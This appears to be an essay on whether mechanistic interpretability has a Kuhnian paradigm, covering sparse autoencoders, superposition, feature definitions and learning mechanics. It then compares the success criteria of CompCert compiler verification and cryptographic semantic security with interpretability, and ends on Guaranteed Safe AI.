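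*Zoom In* supports Sharkey on this last point. Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that certain neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, detect curves. They generated images that made the neurons respond strongly, looked at the photographs that activated them, and tested them on artificial curves. When they rotated a photograph, one neuron gradually stopped responding and its neighbour took over. They also traced how earlier neurons produced the response and how later neurons used it, and they built a working imitation by setting the weights by hand. Although they said that their own field had no shared standards, they described several of these tests as classic methods of visual neuroscience and thought that the set met that field's standards of evidence.

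One commenter with a background in neuroscience found some of the parallels superficial. Most experimental sciences increase or reduce something to see what changes, so interpretability's use of ablation doesn't show that it draws on neuroscience in particular. The commenter also pointed out that the shared ideas date from roughly the 1960s to the 1990s, when brain research and AI research were harder to separate. They granted that computational neuroscience was the best candidate if an existing field other than machine learning had to supply the paradigm, but they thought this a low bar.

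A more serious problem is that Sharkey's definition of a paradigm is weak. He counts any distinct set of concepts or thought patterns, including theories, methods and standards for what makes a legitimate contribution. This is close to Kuhn's broad sense of the word, but Kuhn expected a mature science to have a stronger kind of paradigm, one that makes researchers likely to succeed at its puzzles. Sharkey says that computational neuroscience has not made a huge amount of progress in many years, and he blames the difficulty of experimenting on brains. Adam Shai, who replied to the post, suspects that neuroscientists also lack the right framework. His evidence, which he calls weak, is that the same approach has not got very far with artificial networks either, even though they are easy to experiment on. If Shai is right, interpretability may have inherited its paradigm from a field that lacked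 a mature one.

Sharkey also concedes that the answer depends on which larger field we place interpretability in. As a branch of machine learning, he says, it "could very validly be said to be pre-paradigmatic". Interpretability researchers have had to fight for recognition from other machine learning researchers, and are still trying to get them to accept a common set of facts, concepts and practices. He prefers to see interpretability as a branch of neuroscience, partly because of his own route into the field. Kuhn would instead ask who trains the practitioners and whose approval they need. By that test, there is a strong case for placing interpretability in machine learning, because its researchers have been seeking recognition from others in that field.

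### Two waves of research

Sharkey identifies smaller paradigms, which he calls waves, within the tradition from neuroscience. The idea is his own, but it fits Kuhn's view that a paradigm can belong to a group of fewer than a hundred people.

The first wave ran from about 2012 to 2021. In an early example, Zeiler and Fergus made pictures of what the hidden layers of AlexNet, an image classifier, responded to. Many deep learning researchers doubted that there was any interesting structure to find, so simply finding some was a legitimate contribution. Towards the end of this period, Olah and colleagues stated the approach as three claims: features are the fundamental units of networks, weights connect features into circuits, and similar features and circuits form in different networks. They modelled these on three claims about cells that the biologist Theodor Schwann made in 1839. Schwann's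 last claim was badly wrong, and they warned that theirs were speculative too.

The problem for this wave was polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1, for example, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections between meanings, which a researcher can't consider separately. Neuroscientists had known about such neurons since perhaps 1998 and called the property "mixed selectivity". Sharkey argues that interpretability researchers caused their own crisis by not importing this idea along with the others.

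The second wave began in 2022 with *Toy Models of Superposition*, in which Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to represent more features than they had dimensions. This worked when the features were sparse, meaning each was present in only a few inputs, because features that rarely occur together can share dimensions with little interference. Researchers soon began using sparse autoencoders to separate the features again. In the best-known result, described by elsiejang1 in *Why AI research needs the philosophy of science*, Anthropic applied a sparse autoencoder with 34 million directions to its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 and found one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. When researchers boosted that direction, the model began to mention the bridge unprompted.

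This looks much more like normal science than the first wave does. An admired achievement attracted a group of researchers and left them with puzzles, some of which they could state exactly. One was shrinkage. Suppose a sparse autoencoder has learned a vector of length 1 that points in exactly the direction of an activation of length 10. The right coefficient is 10, but with the training objective from the start of this discussion the autoencoder minimises

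$$(10 - f)^2 + \lambda f$$

and the minimum is at $f = 10 - \lambda/2$. The penalty that keeps most coefficients at zero therefore also makes the remaining ones too small. Researchers responded in 2024 with a series of papers that sought solutions.

The group could tell whether a new design reduced the error, but not whether the network itself used the dictionary items as features. Kuhn's physicist had to show from optical theory that his instrument measured wavelengths, but no comparable theory existed for features. The group had a paradigm for building better autoencoders, but it is much less clear that they had one for interpreting networks.

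### The anomalies behind the crisis of 2025

Sharkey thinks the second wave entered a crisis in 2025. He believes it was finally triggered by a study by Google DeepMind researchers in which sparse autoencoders did poorly on a practical task. *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* also lists several conceptual problems, and he believes many of them arise because "feature" has no satisfactory definition.

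elsiejang1 mentions three candidate definitions. A feature might be any direction in activation space, but this lets in far too much. It might be a property that people can recognise, but then whether a network has a feature depends on who is looking. InceptionV1 has neurons that detect fine detail on one side of a boundary and blur on the other. Olah and colleagues had not expected them, and at first found them mysterious. It would be odd if these neurons began to detect a feature only when somebody understood them. A feature might also be a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron. This doesn't depend on an observer, but to apply it to one network a researcher has to know what a different and larger one would do. A larger version of the small transformer might give each of the 64 numbers its own neuron, in which case "is 42" would be a feature and size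 would not.

A field can survive disagreement about its basic units. Kuhn describes an investigator who asked a chemist and a physicist whether a single atom of helium is a molecule. The chemist said yes, because it behaves like one in the theory of gases, and the physicist said no, because it has no molecular spectrum. Each had a procedure that gave a clear answer, and colleagues who would have answered the same way. Interpretability researchers, by contrast, can disagree about whether something is a feature even when they work on the same network with the same tools.

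Multidimensional features are a problem for anyone who thinks of a feature as a single direction. Researchers have found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. If Monday is day 0, we can write the position of day $k$ as

$$\left(\cos \tfrac{2\pi k}{7},\ \sin \tfrac{2\pi k}{7}\right)$$

Neither coordinate identifies the day by itself. Tuesday and Sunday, for example, have the same first coordinate, so a researcher needs the second to tell them apart. This makes it natural to call the circle one feature with two dimensions. If the model also has a direction that separates weekends from working days, researchers have no agreed way to decide whether that direction is a second feature or whether it and the circle together form one feature with three dimensions.

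According to the superposition hypothesis, a network places features at angles to one another because it has too few dimensions to keep them all perpendicular. This explains why the days might overlap, but not why they are arranged in a circle with Tuesday between Monday and Wednesday.

Splitting and absorption can occur when researchers change the size of the dictionary. In elsiejang1's example, a medium-sized autoencoder has an item for dogs, a larger one has separate items for poodles and golden retrievers, and a still larger one has an item for wet golden retrievers. Sharkey notes that small dictionaries miss features, but the items in large ones are not basic units.

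We can see why this happens in the small transformer. Its lookup table produces only 64 different activations, so a dictionary of 256 items has room for one item per number, and would then reconstruct every activation perfectly with a single item. No other perfect reconstruction has a smaller sparsity penalty, because when vectors of length 1 add up to an activation, their coefficients can't sum to less than its length. So by the standard of the training objective, the best explanation of these activations is a copy of the lookup table. That copy contains nothing about size, although the attention head's scores depend on size.

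Feature absorption is a subtler effect of the same penalty. Suppose the network marks numbers above 50 with a vector $d_1$ and also marks 63 with a perpendicular vector $d_2$, both of length 1. The activation for 63 then contains $d_1 + d_2$. If an autoencoder has an item for each vector, its penalty on this input is $2\lambda$. If it replaces the item for 63 with one that points along $d_1 + d_2$, the penalty falls to $\sqrt{2}\lambda$, or about $1.41\lambda$. The item for "above 50" now stays off when the input is 63. A researcher who looked at the inputs that activate this item would probably still label it "above 50". That label would be wrong for 63, and the error would come from the autoencoder's penalty rather than from the network.

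Finally, researchers disagree about what it means for a representation to spread over several layers, attention heads or parallel branches. If one layer holds half of the information about size and the next layer holds the rest, an autoencoder applied to only one layer will miss part of it. Sharkey asks whether a feature counts as present if a linear calculation can recover it from the activations, and whether it still counts if the calculation has to be nonlinear. Researchers have proposed partial solutions for particular cases, but he thinks these either conflict with one another or don't address the other anomalies. He hopes parameter decomposition, which divides a network's weights rather than its activations, will solve several of these problems together, but he doesn't claim it is a new paradigm yet.

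Only some items on this list are anomalies in Kuhn's sense, which requires a finding that the paradigm ought to explain. Circular features and splitting qualify, because researchers expected a stable list of features, each with one direction. The lack of an agreed definition of a feature was not a discovery made in 2025, because the field had never had one. This is some evidence that Sharkey's crisis includes unresolved questions that predate the paradigm.

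### Three candidate paradigms

Another commenter suggested that it would be simpler to say the field lacks good paradigms. They had already argued this in a 2024 post, which gives each of three candidate paradigms scores out of five for how well supported it is, how widely it applies, and how well other researchers can build on it.

| Candidate | Support | Generality | Open-endedness |
|---|---|---|---|
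| Mathematical framework of transformers | 4.5 | 5 | 5 |
| Linear representation hypothesis | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Superposition hypothesis | 3 | 4 | 5 |

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits", which Anthropic researchers published in 2021, rewrites a transformer's calculations as a sum of simpler ones. It separates how much an attention head attends to each position from what it copies from there. For the small transformer, this gives two tables of 64 by 64 entries. The first gives the head's attention score for each input number, depending on the number in the last position. The second gives each input number's contribution to the score of each possible answer. For the input 8, 41, 17 and 42, a reader would look up four entries in the first table, convert them into shares, and add up four columns of the second table, weighted by those shares.

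This is exact and applies to all kinds of transformers. The post deducts half a point for gaps it describes as repairable, such as the framework's neglect of layer normalisation, a step that rescales activations. Its main criticism is that the framework describes the model at too low a level, like answering a question about an animal's goals with a full account of its chemistry. In the small transformer, the two tables have 8,192 entries in total, the same as the number of weights. The rewriting makes the structure easier to see, but the reader still has to find the pattern.

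The linear representation hypothesis holds that networks represent features as directions in activation space. Researchers have found such directions for things as varied as truth, sentiment, places on a map and the state of a board game. The post still rates the hypothesis poorly. Networks contain nonlinear steps, and nobody has worked out where linearity should fail. A feature is also hard to define without mentioning directions, which makes the hypothesis circular. Most importantly, the hypothesis rarely yields predictions. A researcher who finds a linear representation can cite it as the explanation, but if the search fails, the cause may be a poor dataset, an unsuitable model, or a property that the network represents in some other way.

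The superposition hypothesis does better because it gives researchers more to do, such as trying to separate the overlapping features or asking whether attention heads and whole circuits overlap as well. But the evidence for it is weaker than it may seem. Neurons with several meanings are easy to find, but they have other possible explanations. For example, a network might have no more features than dimensions but represent them along directions that don't line up with single neurons. Sparse autoencoders find items people can understand, but that doesn't prove much either. The post describes an imaginary world with three kinds of animal that differ only in leg and tail length. A sparse autoencoder would probably find one item per kind of animal and miss the two variables that distinguish them.

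These criteria are stricter than Kuhn's in one respect, because Kuhn allows a paradigm to begin with a theory that has known gaps, as Franklin's did. By Kuhn's standard, superposition is a better candidate than its score of three for support suggests. It still falls short because it does not give researchers a way to tell when they have solved a problem correctly.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

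When Sharkey said that a disappointing paradigm is still a paradigm, a commenter called TsviBT asked what word he would use instead of "preparadigmatic". TsviBT said that people who call the field preparadigmatic mean it has no remotely satisfactory paradigm for the parts that really matter. TsviBT wanted a term for all fields that don't yet have a good and relevant paradigm, because such fields have much in common, including how people should approach research in them and recruit others. The commenter who preferred "lacks good paradigms" asked what the new term would add, and TsviBT replied that a word makes it easier for people to recognise the category and coordinate around it.

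Sharkey has a point if "paradigm" means any shared set of habits. But TsviBT's condition that the paradigm be good is close to Kuhn's account of a mature science. Kuhn did not require a paradigm to address what outsiders care about. He warned that it can keep scientists away from socially important problems that they cannot turn into puzzles. His example was curing cancer. Interpretability researchers could therefore have a good paradigm for sparse autoencoders and still not know how to answer the questions that led many of them into the field.

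In the comments on *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic*, Shai doubted that much was at stake beyond semantics and asked what the typical researcher should do differently if Sharkey was right. Sharkey replied that he wasn't sure the debate affected anyone's actions much. He said that knowing more neuroscience might have saved interpretability researchers some time, though not a huge amount, and that he thinks interpretability is now a better source of interesting ideas than neuroscience.

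Another commenter raised an objection with practical consequences. They complained that Sharkey's history leaves out research on explainable AI and causal discovery from outside the mechanistic community, and that this community keeps running into problems outsiders have already documented. As an example of a neglected warning, they cited a well-known study that applied neuroscience methods to a microprocessor. The complaint has some support. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka report that much early mechanistic work appeared on blogs and forums, and that researchers who studied language models were mostly unaware of it. Mechanistic researchers later adopted probing, the training of simple classifiers on activations, though others had used it long before.

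Kuhn's electricians mostly read one another's work. Two groups that study the same networks without reading each other's work are likely to repeat it, whether or not either has a paradigm. Repeated mistakes are therefore weak evidence about which of Kuhn's stages the field is in, though they are good evidence that researchers should read more widely.

### What has happened since mid-2025

The groups may be coming together. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes previously scattered communities that increasingly met under the name "mechanistic interpretability", and treats much older work as part of the field's history. In the 1990s, for instance, researchers extracted simple rule-following machines from recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The survey describes this work as a forerunner of the search for circuits.

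It also contains evidence that the field has exemplars, the solved problems that Kuhn thought students learn from. Three of its chapters use induction heads as a case study. These are attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. If a text contains "Mrs Dalloway" and later "Mrs" again, they help the model predict "Dalloway". Barez and colleagues also provide code notebooks for reproducing key findings. A newcomer who works through them learns much as Kuhn's physics student does.

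But they say that the field's scope and standards are still evolving and that it needs a common framework for evaluating its claims, which they propose. They also describe six orientations among researchers. Some aim at complete understanding and others at particular safety problems. Others study how models learn, trace the causes of behaviour over time, get models to interpret themselves, or automate the research. Most of these could coexist in a mature science as different jobs. Simon and colleagues say that mechanistic interpretability has recently split into ambitious and pragmatic camps. This division is more fundamental, because the two camps disagree about what the field should be trying to achieve.

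*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar disagreement in philosophical terms. It characterises mechanistic interpretability as a form of scientific realism, in which researchers hope to discover the one true algorithm in a network, and contrasts this with a growing preference for explanations that are useful for a particular purpose. Philosophers and interpretability researchers have begun to work together more, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends, and a major conference in 2026 included a workshop on philosophy and machine learning.

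Sharkey, like Kuhn, counts a turn to philosophy among the signs of a crisis. But philosophical debate is also common before a field has its first paradigm, so it doesn't show whether interpretability is in crisis or preparadigmatic.

### Learning mechanics as a possible framework

In April 2026 Simon and colleagues proposed that the missing framework might come from outside interpretability. They think a theory of how networks train is emerging, which they call learning mechanics. During training, the gradient (the direction in which the error changes fastest) moves a network through the space of possible weights, much as forces move objects through space in ordinary mechanics. They expect learning mechanics to become the physics of deep learning, with mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning.

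They describe mechanistic interpretability as still largely qualitative and dependent on human judgement. They also identify four assumptions that a theory of training could make precise. In the small transformer, linear representability would mean that a direction represents size. Locality would mean that a researcher can find the calculation in particular parts, such as one head. Sparsity would mean that each feature or circuit matters for only a few inputs. Compositionality would mean that the whole calculation is built from simpler steps like scoring, blending and decoding. A theory might derive these assumptions from the data and the training process.

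Learning mechanics already has something like an exemplar. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights. Its best value normally differs between small and large networks, and finding it for a large one by trial and error takes a lot of compute. Theorists worked out how to scale a network's settings with its width so that the best learning rate stays nearly the same, which lets developers find it on a small network and reuse it on a large one. Other researchers have extended the approach to networks of different depths, which is how Kuhn thought scientists use a solved problem. The theory is still incomplete because it describes networks as they become infinitely wide and does not fully explain why the method works so well at realistic sizes.

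Researchers have also made progress on one of Sharkey's anomalies. Simon and colleagues cite work that traces the geometry of features to correlations in the data. The days of the week show how this could happen. Suppose the statistical similarity between two days in a body of text depends only on how far apart they are in the week, and falls as the distance grows. Each row in the table of similarities is then the previous row shifted by one place. Apart from a constant, the strongest patterns in such a table are usually a sine wave and a cosine wave that repeat once a week. A network that has to compress the table into a few dimensions will tend to keep these two waves, which place the days in a circle. On this account, the order of the days comes from the data, so it is no longer an unexplained property of the features.

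Learning mechanics is much less certain to give interpretability a paradigm. Simon and colleagues list the formal definition of a feature as an open problem, one of ten that they expect theorists to be able to solve within a decade. They also acknowledge that there is no unified, solvable model of networks that are both deep and nonlinear, as all practical networks are. Even a successful theory would be too low-level to answer questions about meaning by itself. It might predict that the small transformer will represent size along a direction, but someone would still have to judge whether "size" was an adequate description. Interpretability researchers would also have to adopt the theory for it to become their paradigm.

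### What each answer would change in practice

If the field is preparadigmatic, researchers should be slow to agree on standard measurements. An essay in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread argues that mature fields can rely on summary statistics because they have settled on the right ones and know their pitfalls. In a young field, summary statistics can mislead because they may not measure what researchers think they do, or may hide the complexity researchers want to study. For example, researchers who judged dictionaries of the small transformer's activations only by reconstruction and sparsity would choose the copy of the lookup table. Funders of a preparadigmatic field also have reason to support several quite different approaches at once, since nobody knows which will produce the first convincing achievement.

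If Sharkey is right that an established wave is in crisis, researchers can narrow their search for a replacement. Any replacement should explain the anomalies he lists, including feature splitting and circular features, without losing what sparse autoencoders have already achieved. Some researchers could also reasonably continue with second-wave methods, which Sharkey says can still make real progress. Similarly, the astronomers Kuhn describes were right to keep Newton's law when the moon's motion did not fit it.

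TsviBT's view is more about recruitment. If the questions that matter have no good paradigm, a newcomer who learns to train slightly better autoencoders may be learning the wrong skills, and senior researchers should encourage more people to look for new foundations. If learning mechanics is the right foundation, some of those people should study how networks train, and work with theorists who can turn assumptions about features into predictions.

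Some improvements are worthwhile whether or not interpretability is preparadigmatic. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points to the reforms psychologists adopted when many of their published findings failed to replicate, including announcing a study's design in advance, using larger samples, and correcting for the number of hypotheses tested. These reforms protect researchers from being misled by chance, and researchers can adopt them without agreeing on what a feature is.

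## What do compiler verification and cryptography have that interpretability lacks?

Larger samples and designs announced in advance make experiments more reliable, but researchers still have to decide what result would count as success. Two other fields of computer science have defined success with unusual precision. Compiler researchers can state as a theorem what it means to translate a program correctly, and cryptographers can define what it means for an encryption scheme to keep a message secret. Both definitions are natural models for defining a complete explanation.

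### How CompCert states success

A compiler translates a program from a language people write, such as C, into instructions a processor can run. Most compilers also reorganise the program to make it faster, and a mistake in this work can turn a correct program into a faulty one without warning. CompCert is a C compiler with a mathematical proof that its translation preserves what the program does (Leroy, 2009, *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*).

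The theorem needs a source semantics, which is a mathematical definition of what every C program does, and a target semantics, which does the same for assembly, a readable form of the processor's instructions. Each semantics assigns a program an observable behaviour $B$. This records every input and output, and whether the program finishes, runs for ever or goes wrong. A program goes wrong if it does something undefined, such as dividing by zero or reading past the end of an array. If $S \Downarrow B$ means that program $S$ runs with behaviour $B$, the theorem is

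$$\forall S, C,\ \forall B \notin \text{Wrong}:\quad \text{Comp}(S) = \text{OK}(C)\ \wedge\ S \Downarrow B\ \Longrightarrow\ C \Downarrow B$$

If the compiler accepts a source program $S$ and produces code $C$, and $S$ has a behaviour $B$ that is not an error, then $C$ also has behaviour $B$. Leroy considered requiring $S$ and $C$ to behave identically in every case, but that would rule out reasonable compilers. If a program divides by zero and never uses the result, a compiler may delete the division, so the compiled code runs normally even though the source program fails with an error.

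Leroy proves the theorem with a technique called simulation, which a two-line program can illustrate. The source program has two variables, $x$ and $y$, and the compiler keeps both in the same register, $R$, a storage slot inside the processor.

| Line | Source program | Compiled program | After the line, if $x = 5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `y = 100 / x` | `R = 100 / R` | $x = 5$, $y = 20$, $R = 20$ |
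| 2 | `print y` | `print R` | Both programs have printed 20 |

To prove that the programs match, we choose a relation between their states and show that it holds at the start and that every step preserves it. Our relation is that both programs are at the same line, and every variable the source program will read again has the same value as its register. At the start, $R$ holds $x$. After line 1, $y$ and $R$ both equal $100/x$. A relation that required every variable to match its register would fail here, since $R$ is 20 when $x$ is 5, but ours allows the mismatch because the source program won't read $x$ again. At line 2 both programs print the same number. The argument covers every non-zero $x$ without running either program. If $x$ is zero, the source program goes wrong and the theorem does not apply.

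Leroy uses essentially this relation for the stage of CompCert that assigns variables to registers. The compiler now has 15 such stages. Each has its own proof, and chaining these proofs gives the full theorem. The version Leroy describes took about three person-years and 42,000 lines in Coq, a program that checks every step of a proof. About three-quarters of those lines were proof.

Finding a good assignment of variables to registers is hard, so CompCert leaves it to an unproven routine and then checks each answer with a small program that Leroy proved correct. If the check fails, compilation stops, so nobody has to trust the routine or understand how it found its answer.

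Leroy points out that a compiler that rejects every program counts as verified under the theorem, because it never produces wrong code. He treats success on useful programs as a matter of quality, which developers assess by ordinary testing. So even an exact criterion can have a useless solution, just as a list of all a network's weights is a valid but useless explanation of it.

### What testing found

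In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) independently tested whether such a proof is worth the effort. They wrote Csmith, which generates random C programs that each print a number summarising their calculations. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the results, and looked for any output that differed from the majority's. They didn't need to know the right answer in advance, but every program had to have only one correct meaning. Csmith therefore had to avoid 191 kinds of behaviour that the C standard leaves undefined, and its programs could not depend on 52 more that the standard leaves to the compiler.

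Over three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to the developers of 11 compilers. Of these, 79 were in GCC and 202 in LLVM, the two main open-source compilers. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

CompCert also had bugs at first. One version miscompiled a comparison between −1 and a number that was always 0 or 1. This bug and five like it were in the part that reads C source code, which the proof did not cover. Two other bugs came from the formal description of the target machine, which did not limit the size of a number in a PowerPC instruction. The next tool in the chain rejected the oversized number, so no faulty program resulted. After the developers expanded the verified part, Yang and colleagues spent about six years of processor time testing a newer version and found no case where it produced wrong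 code. They emphasised that CompCert had none of the errors they had found in the optimising stages of every other compiler.

A decade later, *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (Monniaux and Boulmé, 2022) reviewed the bugs found since. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the last stage, which expands and prints the assembly instructions. One variant of CompCert emitted the instruction for "both" instead of the one for "not both".

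They also found mistakes in the specification itself. Some instruction sequences overwrote registers that the specification listed as untouched. This seems to have done no harm, because CompCert happened not to keep lasting data in those registers. But a developer could have added a common optimisation, completed every proof, and still ended up with a compiler that produced wrong code.

According to CompCert's manual, the proofs cover about 90% of the compiler's algorithms. The rest includes the steps that turn assembly into a finished program, as well as preprocessing, the first stage, which has no mathematical specification, so nobody can state a theorem about it. The manual also notes that observable behaviour does not include running time or memory use. Engineers who use CompCert where errors are dangerous must account for these limits. *Certified Compilation in the TELEPERM XS Nuclear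 Safety I&C Platform* (2026) describes a nuclear plant control platform whose developers strictly avoid the CompCert extensions that lack a proof.

### How cryptographers define secrecy

People used secret codes for thousands of years before anyone defined secrecy precisely. Claude Shannon did so in 1949, but his standard of perfect secrecy requires a key that is as long as the message and never reused. In the 1970s researchers invented public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message with a published key but only the owner of a private key can decrypt it. Their main standard was that encryption should be easy to do and hard to reverse without the private key.

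Goldwasser and Micali argued in *Probabilistic Encryption* (1984) that this standard was too weak. An attacker who cannot recover a whole message may still be able to work out something about it. Another researcher showed that a proposed scheme for playing poker by telephone had this flaw, because players could easily compute one bit of information about cards that were supposed to be hidden.

Goldwasser and Micali's first attempt at a better standard, in *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker* (1982), required that an attacker with the encrypted text obtain no information about the original. By 1984 they had a more careful version, now called semantic security, which requires that anything an attacker can efficiently compute about the message from the encrypted text can also be efficiently computed without it. This allows for what the attacker already knows. If three-quarters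 of the possible messages are in English, anyone can guess "English" and be right 75% of the time, and the scheme is secure in this respect if seeing the encrypted text doesn't noticeably improve those odds. The same must hold for every other property of the message.

Cryptographers usually work with an equivalent definition in the form of a game. A challenger creates a pair of keys and gives the attacker the public one. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length, $m_0$ and $m_1$. The challenger flips a coin to get $b = 0$ or $b = 1$, encrypts $m_b$, and hands over the result. The attacker then makes a guess $b'$, and the attacker's advantage is

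$$\text{Adv} = \left|\Pr[b' = b] - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

Someone who guesses at random has an advantage of zero. A scheme is secure if no efficient attacker has more than a negligible advantage.

A scheme fails in this game if it always encrypts a message the same way, as basic RSA does. The attacker can encrypt $m_0$ with the public key, compare the result with what the challenger sent, and win every time. Secure public-key encryption therefore has to be randomized, and Goldwasser and Micali designed a scheme that was.

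In the usual presentation of their scheme, the public key contains a number $n$, the product of two secret primes, and a number $y$ that is not a square modulo $n$. (A square modulo $n$ is the remainder that some square number leaves after division by $n$.) The sender picks a random $r$, then sends $r^2 \bmod n$ to encrypt 0 or $y r^2 \bmod n$ to encrypt 1. If $n = 7 \times 11 = 77$ and $y = 6$, then 0 becomes 4 and 1 becomes 24 when $r = 2$, and 0 becomes 23 and 1 becomes 61 when $r = 10$. The receiver, who knows the factor 7, divides the ciphertext by it. Squares leave a remainder of 1, 2 or 4, so 4 and 23 decrypt to 0. The other two, 24 and 61, leave 3 and 5, so they decrypt to 1. With primes hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to tell these squares from non-squares without the factors.

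The proof of security is a reduction, an argument that anyone who could win the game could also solve this hard problem. Suppose an attacker guesses the encrypted bit correctly 51% of the time, and we want to know whether some number $z$ is a square. We multiply $z$ by a random square, and half of the time also by $y$, which turns a square into a non-square and vice versa. The result looks just like an ordinary encrypted bit, so we give it to the attacker. If we multiplied by $y$, we reverse the attacker's answer. Each answer is then right about $z$ with probability 0.51, and a majority vote over 50,000 attempts would be wrong less than once in 10,000 cases. So if telling squares from non-squares is hard, no efficient attacker can have even this small advantage. Goldwasser and Micali assumed, without proof, that the problem is hard, because mathematicians had long tried and failed to solve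 such problems.

### How provably secure systems fail

Neal Koblitz and Alfred Menezes are the best-known critics of this way of working. In *Another look at "provable security"* (2007), they argued that the theorem-and-proof style of mathematics often has limited relevance to cryptography and leads to confusing papers. Their *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security* (2019) collects cases of systems that broke despite proofs of their security.

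In their account, a security proof depends on a precise description of the protocol, a definition of the attacker, explicit assumptions, and the proof itself. Any of these can be wrong. In 2009 Yehuda Lindell proved the security of a method that two Bluetooth devices use to agree on a secret key. The devices exchange points on a curve, each with two coordinates. Each device then computes a six-digit number from the exchange, and the owner confirms that the two numbers match. Nine years later, Biham and Neumann broke the method with an attack that intercepts the points and replaces the second coordinate of each with zero. The six-digit numbers still match, because real devices compute them from the first coordinates only. In a quarter of cases, both devices compute a key of zero, which the attacker knows.

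Lindell's proof covered a slightly different protocol from the one in phones and headphones. It treated each point as a single object and used the whole point to compute the six-digit number, which would have exposed the change almost every time.

Side channels are a more general problem. A standard definition gives the attacker messages and encrypted texts, but a real attacker may also measure how long a device takes or how much power it draws. In 2001 James Manger broke a version of RSA by using clues such as the wording of error messages and the time that decryption took to fail. Fixing one leak can create another. Engineers may add dummy steps to hide the timing of secret-dependent steps, but an attacker who can make the hardware malfunction can identify the dummies, because an error in one of them does not change the output.

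Oded Goldreich defended provable security in *On Post-Modern Cryptography* (2006), where he rejected the critique outright and said it rested on misconceptions about theoretical research. Koblitz and Menezes report that Jonathan Katz, another defender, called it "snobbery at its purest" to dismiss cryptographic proofs for falling short of the standards of pure mathematics, and they agree with him. They accept that proofs make designers more precise, rule out whole classes of attack, and sometimes expose a weakness when an attempted proof fails. They advise calling the result an argument instead of a proof, so that people outside the field feel free to question it.

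Theorists have also responded by adding leaks to the definition of the attacker. A precise definition makes such repairs possible. After the Bluetooth attack, researchers could identify exactly where the proof and the product differed, which would have been much harder with only a general claim that the protocol was secure.

### Two kinds of specification

In interpretability, "specification" can mean either a specification of behaviour, which defines what the network must do, or a specification of explanation, which defines what relation must hold between an explanation and the network it explains. People who say interpretability lacks a specification may mean either one, and the two problems have different solutions.

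The small transformer's behaviour is easy to specify, since it should return the largest of the four numbers. Nobody knows how to write a specification for a chatbot that should be helpful and honest. The training objective can't serve as one, because it only rewards good outputs on the training examples, and many networks can do equally well on those while behaving differently on other inputs. Developers often train a network because they can't define the task well enough to program it.

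Partial specifications are sometimes possible. In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved properties of a family of experimental networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions, such as that a network would not recommend a particular manoeuvre when the other aircraft was in a certain range of positions. The proofs covered every input in the range but did not explain how the networks worked.

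CompCert's theorem covers whether compiled code preserves the behavior of its source program, without specifying what that program should do. If a payroll program underpays everyone, so will the code CompCert produces from it. Leroy explicitly separates the two questions. Someone else may prove that the source program does what its users want, and his theorem then carries that result over to the compiled code. A definition of a successful explanation could similarly set out when an explanation matches a network, without addressing whether the network behaves well.

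A trained network has no source program, but that doesn't rule out such a theorem for interpretability. The theorem needs two semantics and a relation between them, regardless of which program came first. The network already has a semantics, since its weights and the rules of computer arithmetic determine every output, but the explanation usually lacks one. For example, "the head picks out the largest number" has no definite consequences until someone turns it into a specific calculation.

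Programmers also sometimes work backwards from compiled code. The Hasp Project's *Progress in Formal Verification of Compilers* (2024), a set of lecture slides, describes a method that turns machine code into a more readable program and proves the two equivalent. Researchers used related techniques on seL4, an operating system core of about 9,500 lines of C, to check the output of GCC, a compiler with no correctness proof. Automatic tools matched the compiled code to the C for almost all of the program at a low level of optimisation, but for only about 55% at the next level up. The more GCC had rearranged the program, the harder it was to match the two versions. A trained network could be even harder to work backwards from, because training never started from a readable program whose structure it might preserve.

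CompCert's relation is exact, but networks usually approximate, so a single wrong answer from the small transformer would make the claim "it returns the largest number" false. To use a weaker relation, we would have to specify which inputs it covers and how much error it allows.

The other obstacle is that CompCert's theorem covers only observable behaviour, by design. Under it, the sorting program would count as a correct translation of a flawless transformer, however the transformer worked inside, and interpretability researchers care about the inside. The simulation argument is closer to what they want, because it relates the states of the two programs at every step. But Leroy uses this relation only as a tool, so any relation that completes the proof will do. In interpretability the relation would be part of the claim, so researchers would also need rules about which relations count.

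Cryptography suggests a different definition, based on semantic security. We might call an explanation complete if it lets someone efficiently work out anything about the network's behaviour that they could efficiently work out from the network itself. A list of the network's weights would meet this definition, so we would also need to limit the explanation's length. Hardly any explanation would then pass, because someone could always ask for the third decimal place of one of the network's output scores.

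Goldwasser and Micali wanted attackers to learn no facts about a message, so they did not have to decide which facts were relevant. Someone writing a short explanation wants readers to learn a lot about some facts and has to leave out others. A similar definition of explanation would therefore need a list of permitted questions, and cryptography does not help us choose them.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

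Some researchers think that AI systems can have formal guarantees even though nobody can fully specify good behaviour. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues propose three components for such guarantees. A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification if the world model is right. The guarantee may be probabilistic, such as a limit on the chance of a harmful outcome over a year.

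A safety specification can be much smaller than a full specification of behaviour, because it only has to rule out certain outcomes, not define what makes an answer good. The verifier may also be able to check each of the network's plans before anyone carries it out, as CompCert checks the output of its unproven register routine. People could then have a guarantee about a system they do not understand at all.

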